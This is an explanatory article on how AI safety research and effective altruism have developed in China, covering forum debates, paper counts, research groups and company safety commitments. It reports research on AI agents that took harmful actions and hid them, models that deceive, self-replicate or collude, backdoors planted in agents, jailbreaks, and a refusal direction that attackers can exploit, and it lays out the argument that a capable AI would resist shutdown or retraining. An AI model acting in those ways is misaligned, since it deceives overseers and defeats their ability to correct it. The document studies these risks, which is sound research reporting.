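# AI safety and effective altruism in China: how far concern about superintelligence has spread, and what has held it back

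## The 2023 claim that China had no AI safety field

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Part of it deals with superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and the chance that people could not control one. Researchers in the United States and Britain have worked on that problem for about two decades. China trains some of the most capable AI models in the world, so it matters whether anyone there works on it too. In April 2023, a Chinese writer on LessWrong, an American web forum that hosted much of the early debate on AI risk, said that hardly anyone in China did and gave reasons.

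### Superintelligence risk and alignment

Chinese scientists set out a case for worrying about superintelligence in 2021, when Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory and a dean at Peking University, coauthored a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as humans across most intellectual work. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, summarises the reasoning. An AGI could do AI research, so it could help to build a better system, which could then build a better one still. This recursive self-improvement might carry AI far past human ability in an "intelligence explosion". The argument does not require the AI to be malicious. Gao and his coauthors wrote that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

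Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them, could arise by default because of how the systems are built. Developers train an AI system rather than writing its goals line by line, and training can leave it with a goal slightly different from the one they intended. In a weak system, developers can fix this. A very capable system would have a reason to prevent the fix, because being switched off or retrained would stop it from achieving its current goal, and it is assumed to plan better than the people trying to intervene. At the extreme, loss of control becomes an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Alignment is the technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Interpretability, a branch of alignment, studies a model's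 internal workings to find out how it arrives at its answers.

AI scientists disagree about how likely any of this is and how soon it might happen, and Sheehan notes that some people in AI policy see the subject as a distraction from existing harms, such as biased sentencing algorithms. People can also accept the argument without thinking it urgent. Gao himself described AGI as a distant possibility at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. A year later, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has warned about AI since leaving Google in 2023, told the same conference that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten its survival. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) recalls scientists and policymakers from China, America and Europe nodding gravely, but doubts that the apparent consensus is very deep.

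### Effective altruism and the Western field

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that began in Britain and the United States, whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good and then act on it. Many early members gave to charities that fight malaria and other diseases in poor countries. Others reasoned that extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing, so even slightly reducing the risk might do more good than any ordinary charity. They saw superintelligence as one of the main things that could cause extinction.

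The reasoning attracted money and people. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, paid for university centres and nonprofit laboratories when few other funders were interested. The careers charity 80,000 Hours told graduates that AI safety was among the best careers they could choose, and student EA groups ran reading courses on alignment. Insiders call this work field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting researchers rather than doing the research. LessWrong belongs to a neighbouring community, the rationalists, who study how to reason better. LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote many of the early arguments that superintelligence could be dangerous.

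The Western field therefore already had a moral outlook, a funder and a recruiting network as it developed. Anyone who wanted to start the same field in China had to decide how much of that to bring over.

### One word for safety and security

It is hard to find out what people in China think about AI safety because Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". A Chinese text on AI *anquan* may be about a system that escapes human control, hackers, or a chatbot that discusses Taiwan in a way the Communist Party dislikes. Translators have to choose between the two English words. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a white paper from a Chinese think tank uses "security", although the passage immediately goes on to mention Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which most English readers would associate with safety.

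Interpretation matters more when the text comes from the Party leadership. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of top leaders that sets economic and social policy about once every five years, called for oversight systems "to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English version. Sheehan inferred that the leaders probably had large-scale threats to the public in mind, because the clause appears in a passage on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, and the document covers AI-generated content elsewhere. It is less clear which threats they meant. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, discussed keeping large general-purpose models controllable.

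Alex Colville takes a darker view of what "safety" means in China in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). He cites a standard from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that approves chatbots before their public launch. The standard lists 31 safety and security risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. A set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

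In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies had signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which Scott Singer, another Carnegie researcher, took as a sign that Chinese and Western developers agreed about catastrophic risks. Colville notes that ten of the seventeen contributed to the regulator's standard, and concludes that the pledge, like the standard, probably puts politics first. This conclusion is weaker than the rest of the argument, because a company has to care about political content to get its chatbot approved, and its engineers may also worry about loss of control. Colville's warning against assuming a shared meaning still holds, and in practice this means checking which risks a Chinese text lists before counting it as evidence.

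### What the post claimed

In April 2023, English-speaking readers were trying to interpret another official text, a new AI guideline from Beijing. Some took it as a sign that China might join a treaty to limit AI. Yudkowsky thought China was about ten years behind America in its awareness of the danger, and hoped for Chinese support for a pause. In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, Lao Mein (2023) told them that they did not understand China. The short post drew more than ninety comments and contains six claims that can be checked.

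1. China had one significant AI safety organisation, Anyuan (安远, in English Concordia AI), and it did only field-building. A list of organisations and what they produce would settle this.
2. One group in the whole country did technical alignment work, and its founder was paying for everything out of his own pocket. Published papers are the obvious test.
3. Too few people were at home both in the Western EA world and in Chinese technical circles. Lao Mein called such people "interfaces" and thought their scarcity the main reason why five years of field-building had produced no field.
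4. Chinese society punishes odd ideas much more harshly than American society does. If so, scientists who speak up about superintelligence should pay for it in reputation or career.
5. Chinese people find the very concept of EA foreign, even repulsive, and think it childish to go to college in order to change the world. An appeal to altruism would then be the wrong way to recruit for alignment. Surveys bear on this, and so does the record of groups that tried.
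6. Official AI guidelines are public relations, or at most domestic regulation of a technology that might threaten stability, and so no sign of concern about extinction. Lao Mein's comparison was that a country which regulates its nuclear power stations has not thereby offered to give up its warheads. Later documents that name loss of control outright would count against the claim, and more so if money or rules followed.

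Lao Mein also predicted that, on the same trajectory, another five years would change nothing. That period runs to April 2028, and some things have already changed. *Nathan Goes to China*, from the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes the opening of an AI safety research hub at a leading Chinese university, where speakers named Western hubs as their models.

In a second post a month after the first, *AI Safety in China*, Lao Mein (2023) guessed that 10 to 20 people held jobs in AI safety in China, most of them expatriates and most of them effective altruists, and that fewer than ten worked on technical alignment. Lao Mein wrote that EA had become "a toxic brand" and proposed cutting ties with it and overpaying good researchers to do open-ended work, perhaps in interpretability, so that they would tell their friends.

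Lao Mein qualified the fourth claim in the comments on the first post, writing that AI safety "isn't even a weird concept here". Lao Mein said that people listen, think about it briefly and forget it, but find EA strange. Coworkers who heard about AI risk found it interesting and said they would consider changing jobs if a company paid well for such work. This account is more hopeful than the post itself, since it suggests that people are put off by the movement that brought the argument to China and hardly at all by the argument.

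### The replies, and how far to trust the post

Haoxing Du, who had not lived in China since 2015, replied to Lao Mein in the thread. She recognised some of what the post described but said that in so large a country it was not the only pattern, and not necessarily the dominant one. Many young Chinese people she knew cared about equality, freedom and altruism. The magazine *Sanlian Life Week* had recently interviewed her about AI safety, and the article had over 100,000 views on WeChat, China's main messaging and publishing app, with only positive comments. A few readers had written to her to learn more about EA or AI safety. She also thought it unfair to accuse Chinese effective altruists of merely hoping that a field would appear, since even in America EA had been far less mainstream five years earlier. The article's reception shows that the subject could find a large and friendly audience,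 but it is weaker evidence of what those readers would do next. WeChat accounts can also choose which comments appear under their articles.

Another commenter complained that the post made factual claims with almost no evidence, not even a link to a Chinese newspaper. The same commenter disputed the nuclear comparison, arguing that rules for civilian reactors are some evidence of a government's readiness to discuss weapons. A third thought the coworkers' answer already contained the solution, which was to "hire people, and pay them money!"

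The complaint about evidence is fair, since the post is the testimony of one insider writing under a pseudonym. Lao Mein specialises in bioinformatics and later worked alone on tokenizers, the programs that cut text into pieces for a language model. In the second post, Lao Mein admitted to having worked only at smaller companies and to having one semester of graduate study, and mentioned hoping to enter AI safety and ask for funding. This gives Lao Mein some interest in concluding that funders should hire technical people in China, but it doesn't make the testimony false. Lao Mein is a good witness to how Chinese colleagues talk about charity, ambition and Americans, but had no better access than most readers to what senior officials believe.

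The head counts fall somewhere in between. Lao Mein looked through China's EA, rationalist and AI safety forums and found mostly expatriates, or people outside the country, posting in English. This is a reasonable way to measure a Chinese EA community, but it would miss a professor in Beijing who worked on the same technical problems and had never heard of the forums. Lao Mein also promised a detailed post, with many citations, on why altruism suits China badly, but no LessWrong post up to September 2024 has a title of that kind.

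The disagreement over scientists' statements is harder to settle. Lao Mein held that Chinese researchers know which phrases get a paper published in the West, and that a remark in a paper from Peking University therefore proves little about the country's intellectuals. Gao's 2021 paper looks like the kind Lao Mein had in mind. Sheehan gives it far more weight, because Gao advises the government and is the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces such concern to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, well before the post. Five weeks after the post, prominent Chinese figures signed a one-sentence international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. A commenter on the second post asked whether that changed anything. Lao Mein could have answered that it did not, because signing a statement commits people to little.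 But anyone who discounts both papers and signatures has to say what would count as evidence, and the natural candidates are research, money and rules.

Different causes could also leave a country without an AI safety field, and the result would look much the same. Lao Mein mainly blamed a lack of go-betweens in April and was asking for salaries in May, and both explanations could be right. A research field needs scientists who do the work and publish it, and companies that apply the results to their own models. It also needs funding, lasting careers, people who seek out recruits, and a motive for those recruits to join, altruistic or otherwise. Outside the laboratories, it needs respected scholars who will speak for it, readers who have met the argument in their own language, and officials willing to back it. People in China also have to believe that American warnings are sincere, because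 the loudest warnings have come from the United States, which Lao Mein described as doing its hardest to cripple Chinese AI.

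## How much technical safety research Chinese laboratories publish, and on what

Lao Mein's claim that only one group in China did technical alignment work is the easiest of the six to check, because researchers publish what they do. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that Lao Mein described as doing nothing but field-building, now keeps a database of Chinese safety papers. According to its figures, Chinese researchers released about 6 papers a month in the half-year after the post and 50 to 60 a month by the middle of 2026. How far this counts against Lao Mein's claim depends on the papers' topics, and many have little to do with superintelligence.

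### Counting the papers

Concordia published its first survey of the field, about 160 pages long, in October 2023, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), a forum post that reproduced the survey's summary. Concordia listed 13 research groups in it. For the follow-up, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia also counted papers on frontier AI safety, meaning research on severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models rather than on content moderation or data security. Chinese researchers had released an average of nearly 15 such papers a month over the previous six months, up from 6 a month in the seven months before that. These averages imply a total of about 130 papers in thirteen months.

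Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, said in *Chinese AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the 2025 edition documents around 31 groups that have each published a few papers on AI safety. Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong have the most groups, whereas in 2024 Concordia found them mainly in Beijing and Shanghai.

Concordia AI released the 2026 edition on 14 July 2026, along with an interactive website. The figure of 50 to 60 papers a month comes from Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, who drew on Concordia's database. He calls it a more than tenfold rise from "a couple of papers a month" in 2023. That starting point looks too low, since Concordia had counted 6 a month for most of that year. Output grew eight to ten times from that level in about three years, and roughly quadrupled at most from the rate of early 2024.

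Some of this growth probably reflects the expansion of research on large language models everywhere since 2023, which could multiply safety papers without raising their share of the total. Tsinghua IIIS's *IIIS Academic Newsletter* (2026) gives a rough idea of that share at one leading computer science institute. Its list of research for January to June 2026 devotes 32 pages to AI, of which safety takes up 3, or about 9%, while large models and robotics take up 13 each. Pages are a crude measure, and IIIS may well give safety more room than most Chinese computer science departments do, because it is led by Andrew Yao, who speaks publicly for AI safety and is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

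Concordia also has an interest in the result of its count. It advises Chinese laboratories on safety, has written a risk management framework with one of them, and explains China to foreign think tanks and companies, so a growing Chinese field is good for its standing. But it published the 2024 dataset with the selection rules, and a sceptic can go through the list and remove anything that doesn't belong.

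### What counts as a Chinese safety paper

Concordia took its scope from the AI safety summit that Britain held in 2023. It counts papers on highly capable general-purpose models, and on specialised models in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. It includes research on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons, and on robustness, which is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. It excludes work on autonomous weapons, the protection of model weights from theft, and the physical security of data centres.

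Concordia sorts the papers within that scope by topic. Alignment is the largest group, and others cover robustness, tests for hazardous abilities, and interpretability. A mixed category called systemic safety includes defences against scientific misuse, deepfake detection, and watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-written text so that software can recognise it later.

The total would rise if Concordia counted papers on smaller models, many of which it says are relevant to safety. The count for interpretability would rise most. Researchers often study the inner workings of small models because large ones are expensive and hard to analyse, and Concordia says this partly explains why it found so little interpretability work in 2024. A narrower definition of safety would cut the total sharply. Someone who cares only about superintelligence would exclude much of the work on robustness, as well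 as the work on watermarks and deepfake detectors, which are useful against fraud but would not help correct an AI system that was resisting correction.

The number of Chinese groups also depends on how "Chinese" is defined. Concordia requires a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors", and its 2024 list of eleven key groups includes Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a team at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Concordia left ByteDance off its chart of the groups' locations because researchers based in the United States had done the relevant work. Excluding both would leave nine key groups.

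The number of groups depends even more on the counting rules than the number of papers does. Concordia looked at the last two or three names on each paper, which in computer science usually belong to the senior people who guided the work. A group made the 2024 list if one such person was listed there on at least three frontier safety papers. The number of groups fell from 13 in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024, even though monthly output had more than doubled, because Concordia had tightened its criteria. It dropped five groups for publishing too little on the subject, merged two at Tsinghua and added four. A professor with a busy laboratory can reach three papers a year without making safety the laboratory's main focus. The 31 groups of 2025 are therefore best read as places where someone senior has taken up the subject, and far fewer would describe themselves as safety laboratories.

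### The main groups

The biggest producer is Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* credits it with roughly one in ten papers in Concordia's database. If it kept that share at the 2026 rate, it would be releasing five or six papers a month, about as many as Concordia found in the entire country in 2023. Much of its work consists of benchmarks, standard sets of test questions for comparing models. SALAD-Bench includes more than 200 questions on dangerous subjects such as biological and chemical harm, malware and psychological manipulation. Another benchmark, FLAMES, tests for ordinary harmlessness and also for Chinese values such as harmony. A developer could use the questions on Chinese values to prepare a chatbot for the censor, so FLAMES covers both meanings of *anquan*.

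Shanghai AI Laboratory has a dedicated safety programme and in 2026 released a safety platform called Shu'an. It also trains its own series of large models, InternLM. According to ChinaTalk, none of the large state-backed institutions works mainly on safety, although Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest.

At Peking University, Yang Yaodong works on problems closer to what Lao Mein meant by alignment. He has written about aligning AI with society as well as with individual users, and about using a weak model to correct a strong one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. Researchers in another Peking laboratory studied whether a language model represents what different characters believe, and found that they could read these beliefs from the model's internal activity with a simple linear formula. Others at the university worked with WeChat's AI team on backdoors,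 which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and triggers later. They attacked AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over several steps, and had considerable success against agents that shop online or operate other software.

Tsinghua University has several safety groups and is one of China's top producers of safety research, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Huang Minlie led the safety work at two units that Concordia's 2024 list combines into one entry. Another group, TSAIL, specialises in attacks on AI systems. It worked with the company RealAI to test how easily doctored images fooled Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V, and it built a team of chatbots to break into systems made up of several cooperating models. Yao's institute has studied catastrophic decisions by AI agents.

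Fudan University's language-processing group in Shanghai has worked on watermarking, the dangers of models using outside tools, and ways to make groups of agents follow social norms. It has also worked on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a model after training. Unlearning matters for safety because a model without the knowledge to make a pathogen cannot explain how to do it, however the request is worded. Shanghai Jiao Tong University has studied the risks of using AI agents in scientific laboratories, and its researchers often publish with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

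Smaller centres occasionally go further than the famous ones. The clearest Chinese attempt in 2024 to test models for dangerous tendencies of their own was Tianjin University's OpenEval, a benchmark that checks for power-seeking, self-awareness and a willingness to cooperate with other AI systems. CnAISDA, which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, adds almost no research to the total because it is a network of people who already work at these institutions.

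Concordia also tried to judge the quality of the research. In eight of the eleven groups of 2024, at least one senior safety author had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or ranked in the top 2% of their field by citations. These honours are mostly for earlier work on other subjects. They show that established scientists were willing to put their names to safety papers, which suggests something about the field's standing in Chinese universities, but judging the research requires reading the papers.

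### Seven papers from one quarter

In *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter covering January to March 2025, Concordia AI picked out seven technical papers from what it called a large number. They show what Chinese researchers were working on and the scope of each result.

*Nuclear Deployed*, from Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, tests whether AI agents take catastrophic actions that nobody asked for. The researchers placed agents in simulated crises, such as wars and pandemics, where being helpful, harmless and honest conflict. They ran 14,400 simulations on 12 leading models. Many of the models chose harmful actions unprompted and then tried to cover them up. Models with stronger reasoning were often more dangerous and more prone to deceive. These results don't show how often a deployed system would behave this way, since a model may treat an invented war as fiction. The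 pattern across models is more worrying than any single simulation, because it gives no support to the hope that better reasoning alone will produce better behaviour.

Two of the papers are about superalignment, the problem of keeping control of systems more capable than the people in charge of them. The usual method of training a chatbot relies on human raters to compare its answers, and it fails once the raters can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu propose recursive self-critiquing as a way round this. An AI gives an answer, then a critique of the answer, then a critique of the critique, and a human judges only the last step. They reason that someone who cannot check a long proof may still be able to tell whether an objection to one line of it is sound. In their experiments, people often found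 a critique of a critique easier to judge than the original answer, and they judged it more accurately. The models did badly at the same task when the work was their own, which is a serious limitation because the method needs a model that can produce honest and useful critiques several levels deep. The experiments also had to use questions whose answers the researchers could establish, so it remains an assumption that the method would work on superhuman systems.

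Alibaba's DAMO Academy tried debate instead. In its experiment, a small model stood in for the human supervisor and a large model for the superhuman AI. On its own, the small model gave the large one poor feedback. The researchers then had two large models argue over a question and let the small model learn from the exchange. This made it a better supervisor, particularly when they combined several small models. Researchers who use debate hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for flaws. An experiment with small models cannot show whether this holds for human judges facing much stronger debaters.

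The chemistry paper, by researchers in Hong Kong and at Shanghai Jiao Tong, addresses the more ordinary problem of answering chemists' questions about synthesis without helping someone make a weapon. The researchers built a dataset of legitimate and harmful requests and used it to train a model, LibraAlign, with direct preference optimisation. This technique takes pairs of responses and makes the model more likely to give the preferred one and less likely to give the rejected one. They claim that LibraAlign beats leading models at staying useful while refusing dangerous requests.

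The other three examine how refusal works inside models. A language model represents whatever it is processing as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers at City University of Hong Kong, Harbin Institute of Technology and Microsoft found that one main direction in this space largely governs refusal. The further a request pushes the point along that direction, the more likely the model is to decline. Smaller directions correspond to related features such as tone and role-play. The work helps to explain why a model refuses, but it also helps attackers, because anyone able to alter the internal numbers can push the model away from refusing. This is a practical concern because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify them.

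A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shanghai AI Laboratory used the same kind of internal picture for defence. Their method, X-Boundary, trains a model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so that it can resist jailbreaks (attempts to get around its restrictions) spread over several messages without refusing innocent questions. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University studied models that process both images and text, and found that certain attention heads, the small components that determine how much each part of the input affects the next step, reacted to unsafe prompts. They used those heads to build a simple detector that flags such prompts before the model produces a word. It cut the success rate of the attacks they tested from 80% to less than 5%, though an attacker who knew about the detector might look for inputs that it misses.

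These seven papers can be sorted by the danger they address. Harmful output means that a model produces content it should refuse, and misuse means that people use AI to build weapons or mount attacks. The loss-of-control category includes research on supervising systems more capable than people.

| Paper's subject | Main institutions | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in simulated crises | Tsinghua, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Loss of control |
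| Recursive self-critiquing | Chinese Academy of Sciences, Xiaohongshu | Loss of control |
| Debate and weak supervisors | Alibaba DAMO Academy | Loss of control |
| Dangerous chemistry | Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shanghai Jiao Tong | Misuse |
| Directions that govern refusal | City University of Hong Kong, Harbin, Microsoft | Harmful output |
| Defence against long jailbreaks | Shanghai Jiao Tong, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Harmful output |
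| Attention heads that react to unsafe prompts | Xi'an Jiaotong | Harmful output |

Sorted this way, three papers (43%) concern loss of control, three (43%) concern harmful output and one (14%) concerns misuse. Harmful output and misuse overlap, since people who jailbreak a model usually want something from it. If the three harmful-output papers are counted as misuse, that category rises to four (57%), and the share for loss of control stays at 43%. The loss-of-control share would fall to 14% only if papers had to show a model actually misbehaving, a standard that would also exclude much Western alignment research.

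Seven papers chosen for being noteworthy are weak evidence of the proportions among hundreds, and Concordia's staff, who care about frontier risks, no doubt favoured papers on them. The same bias applied a year earlier, though, so the two years can be compared. Of the roughly two dozen papers that Concordia singled out in its 2024 report, only two (about 8%) clearly concern loss of control: the Peking work on correcting a strong model with a weak one, and Tianjin's OpenEval. The rise to 43% rests on small numbers and one reader's sorting, so its size means little, but later newsletters also suggest an increase. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, from late 2025, reports work that measures whether AI agents copy themselves, which would make a runaway system much harder to switch off. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) covers interpretability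 and the security of agents, among other subjects.

### Volume, topic and influence

Lao Mein's April 2023 claim that China had one technical group was wrong if "technical" covers everything Concordia counts. Concordia found 13 groups within six months of the post, and the papers that came out in the weeks after it must have been under way when Lao Mein wrote it.

On a stricter definition, Lao Mein's claim holds up fairly well. Lao Mein may have missed a few people, but the field was small. Concordia wrote in 2024 that Chinese alignment research had moved beyond improvements to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that relies on human raters, which suggests that much of the research in 2023 consisted of such improvements. They make chatbots more useful and polite, but they depend on people being able to recognise a good answer, and superalignment cannot assume that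 people will be able to. Tests for risk had likewise concentrated on toxic language, bias and forbidden content, and in 2024 Concordia still described Chinese work on supervising stronger systems as "preliminary attempts".

By 2025 the claim was also wrong under the strict definition. In a single quarter, teams at a university, a state academy and a company each published work on loss of control.

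The remaining difference in volume is hard to measure because nobody has applied Concordia's rules to other countries. Labenz guesses that researchers in the United States and the rest of the English-speaking world release between 50 and a few hundred safety papers a month. If the number is 50, China has already caught up. If it is 300, China produces a fifth or a sixth as much, which would still be a substantial research effort. Labenz concludes that the English-speaking world's output is a multiple of China's, not orders of magnitude larger.

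Paper counts also make Chinese research look stronger than it is, since they give the same weight to a minor variation on a known attack as to a result that opens a new line of research. The AI Frontiers article, published in 2025, described Chinese evaluation of severe risks as "far more nascent" than the technical safety work being done in the United States and Britain. It said Chinese researchers had done little until that year on strategic deception or on the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The article identified a set of tests by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia in July 2025 as the turning point. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, saw the tests as a sign that Chinese practice was converging with American and British practice, both in the risks covered and in the methods. The laboratory ran its tests on Inspect, software written by Britain's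 AI Security Institute.

Borrowing of this kind is common. At the opening of the new university hub, Labenz saw research that displayed the logos of the British institute and of American safety groups such as METR and Redwood Research as prior work and inspiration, and many of the Chinese papers struck him as close counterparts of Western ones. A young field normally begins by repeating what older ones have done, and shared tools make the results comparable, though Lao Mein would probably take the similarity as confirmation that Chinese researchers have learned which subjects please Western reviewers. A detector that stops an attack does so whether its inventor fears extinction or wants a conference publication. Motive matters more for what researchers will do when the subject goes out of fashion. Five groups fell off Concordia's list between 2023 and 2024, so some of the interest may be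 temporary.

ChinaTalk gives an institutional reason for the lack of originality. When AI safety was still an eccentric subject in the West, independent researchers could spend years on strange questions without having to convince a government or company that they mattered. State-backed laboratories are more hierarchical and place more weight on credentials, so young researchers there have less freedom to do this. The argument is plausible, but Chinese universities and companies produced most of the seven papers above, and at least the work on critiques of critiques was not a safe or obvious choice of topic.

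Western researchers pay little attention to AI safety work in China. Labenz learned that a large Chinese technology company runs an AI agent that reads American discussion of AI safety every day and writes a report on it, while no American outlet had covered the opening of the hub. Chinese AI researchers generally publish in English at international conferences, so language is a poor excuse. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, did put a ByteDance paper on unlearning on its list of the best safety papers of 2023, but that team's safety researchers worked in the United States.

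Influence inside China matters more for the risk itself, because safety research can only prevent accidents if the people who build the models use it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Chinese companies do, since a company may apply a published method without announcing it. Their disclosures are not encouraging. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021 and found a published safety result for only 31.

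## What Chinese AI companies do about severe risks

An AI company can promise to manage severe risks, test its models for them, and publish the results. It can also delay or restrict the release of a model that turns out to be dangerous, and employ people to work on these risks full time. Chinese companies started with promises, which take the least effort. In the second half of 2026, a few of them began taking the more demanding steps.

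### Promises and compliance

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, AI developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining which abilities would make a model too dangerous, how the company will look for them and what it will do if it finds them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. Zhipu, a Beijing company now also known as Z.ai, was one of the first to sign.

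That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed a pledge on AI *anquan* through the AI Industry Alliance, which is part of a state think tank. The pledge closely resembles the Seoul text, according to AI Frontiers. In July 2025 companies renewed it, this time without DeepSeek, under the name of CnAISDA at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The renewed pledge puts slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation.

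A company can skip a signing for mundane reasons, and DeepSeek's first promise still stands, but its later conduct was not reassuring. DeepSeek released its V3.2 model late in 2025 and claimed that it came close to the best American models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the company did not appear to have done any safety testing before the release. DeepSeek may have run tests without disclosing them, but in that case outsiders could not tell whether it had kept its promise.

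AI Frontiers found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance in the rest of the world was patchy. The easiest part to check is whether a company has published a safety framework. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks late that year, more than twice as many as at the start. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve, including those of Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, so the practice is no longer only American, but none are from China. Publishing a framework doesn't make a company careful, since many frameworks are vague about what would make the company stop. But without one, people outside the company can't tell what it would consider too dangerous to release.

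The seventeen companies' pledge remains the Chinese industry's main collective promise. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* mentions it alongside the government's governance framework, according to *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026) in the state newspaper *China Daily*. The most substantial step since then came from Zhipu, which withheld a model's weights in August 2026 because of what the model could do. The Seoul commitments were meant to produce this kind of behaviour, but Zhipu made the decision for one model rather than under a rule published in advance, so the October 2025 finding on that point still holds.

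### The Shanghai framework and its red lines

The closest Chinese equivalent to American companies' frameworks is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. Jack Clark of Anthropic welcomed the tests published alongside it as a sign of convergence. The tests covered seven kinds of risk. Three are fairly direct ways of harming people: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and large-scale persuasion or manipulation. The other four concern loss of control. They cover models that deceive their developers, do AI research without supervision, copy themselves to other machines, or collude with one another.

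Each risk has two thresholds. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a danger that the authors consider intolerable. Below the yellow line, a developer can deploy the model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who gets access. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

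None of the models tested in 2025 crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. No model crossed it for cyberattacks or unsupervised AI research. The researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed it for biological and chemical weapons, which leaves developers unsure which precautions apply.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported a second round of tests in February. The researchers added an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. They also studied "mis-evolution", in which an agent that expands its own memory and tools drifts towards unsafe behaviour without anyone retraining it. They observed OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, as it interacted with other agents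 on Moltbook, a social network for AI systems. A new self-replication test limited the model's computing resources. The researchers also proposed and tested ways to reduce these risks.

Enforcement is the weak point, because a red line currently stops a company's model only if the company agrees to stop. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a firsthand account from around the World AI Conference that July, calls Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps China's most technically capable evaluator of frontier models, partly because it trains such models itself. But the paper reports little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a model from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve one. The laboratory also competes with the companies it would be judging. The tests would need to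 come before release because many Chinese companies release their models' weights, and suspending a model does little once thousands of people have copies.

### Concordia's Risk Monitor

But once an open-weight model is released, outsiders can test it as thoroughly as they like. Concordia AI regularly tests both open and closed models on a platform called the Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which covers 15 Chinese and foreign developers and four areas of risk: cyber offence, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. In each area, Concordia uses one set of benchmarks to measure a model's capabilities and another to measure how safely it behaves. It combines the results into a Risk Index, on which models with dangerous abilities and weak safeguards score worst.

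*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported the first results, for the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest index reached by any model had risen 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risk, 17% for chemical risk and 50% for loss of control. These figures track the highest index to date, which cannot fall when safer models come out, so they show how much worse the worst case had become, not whether the typical model had got worse.

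The results for individual companies were more mixed. The index stayed low in all four areas for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. It rose early and then fell for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba (the Qwen series) and the Shanghai company MiniMax, including in cyber offence. These models were presumably not getting less capable, so the fall suggests that their developers had improved the safeguards.

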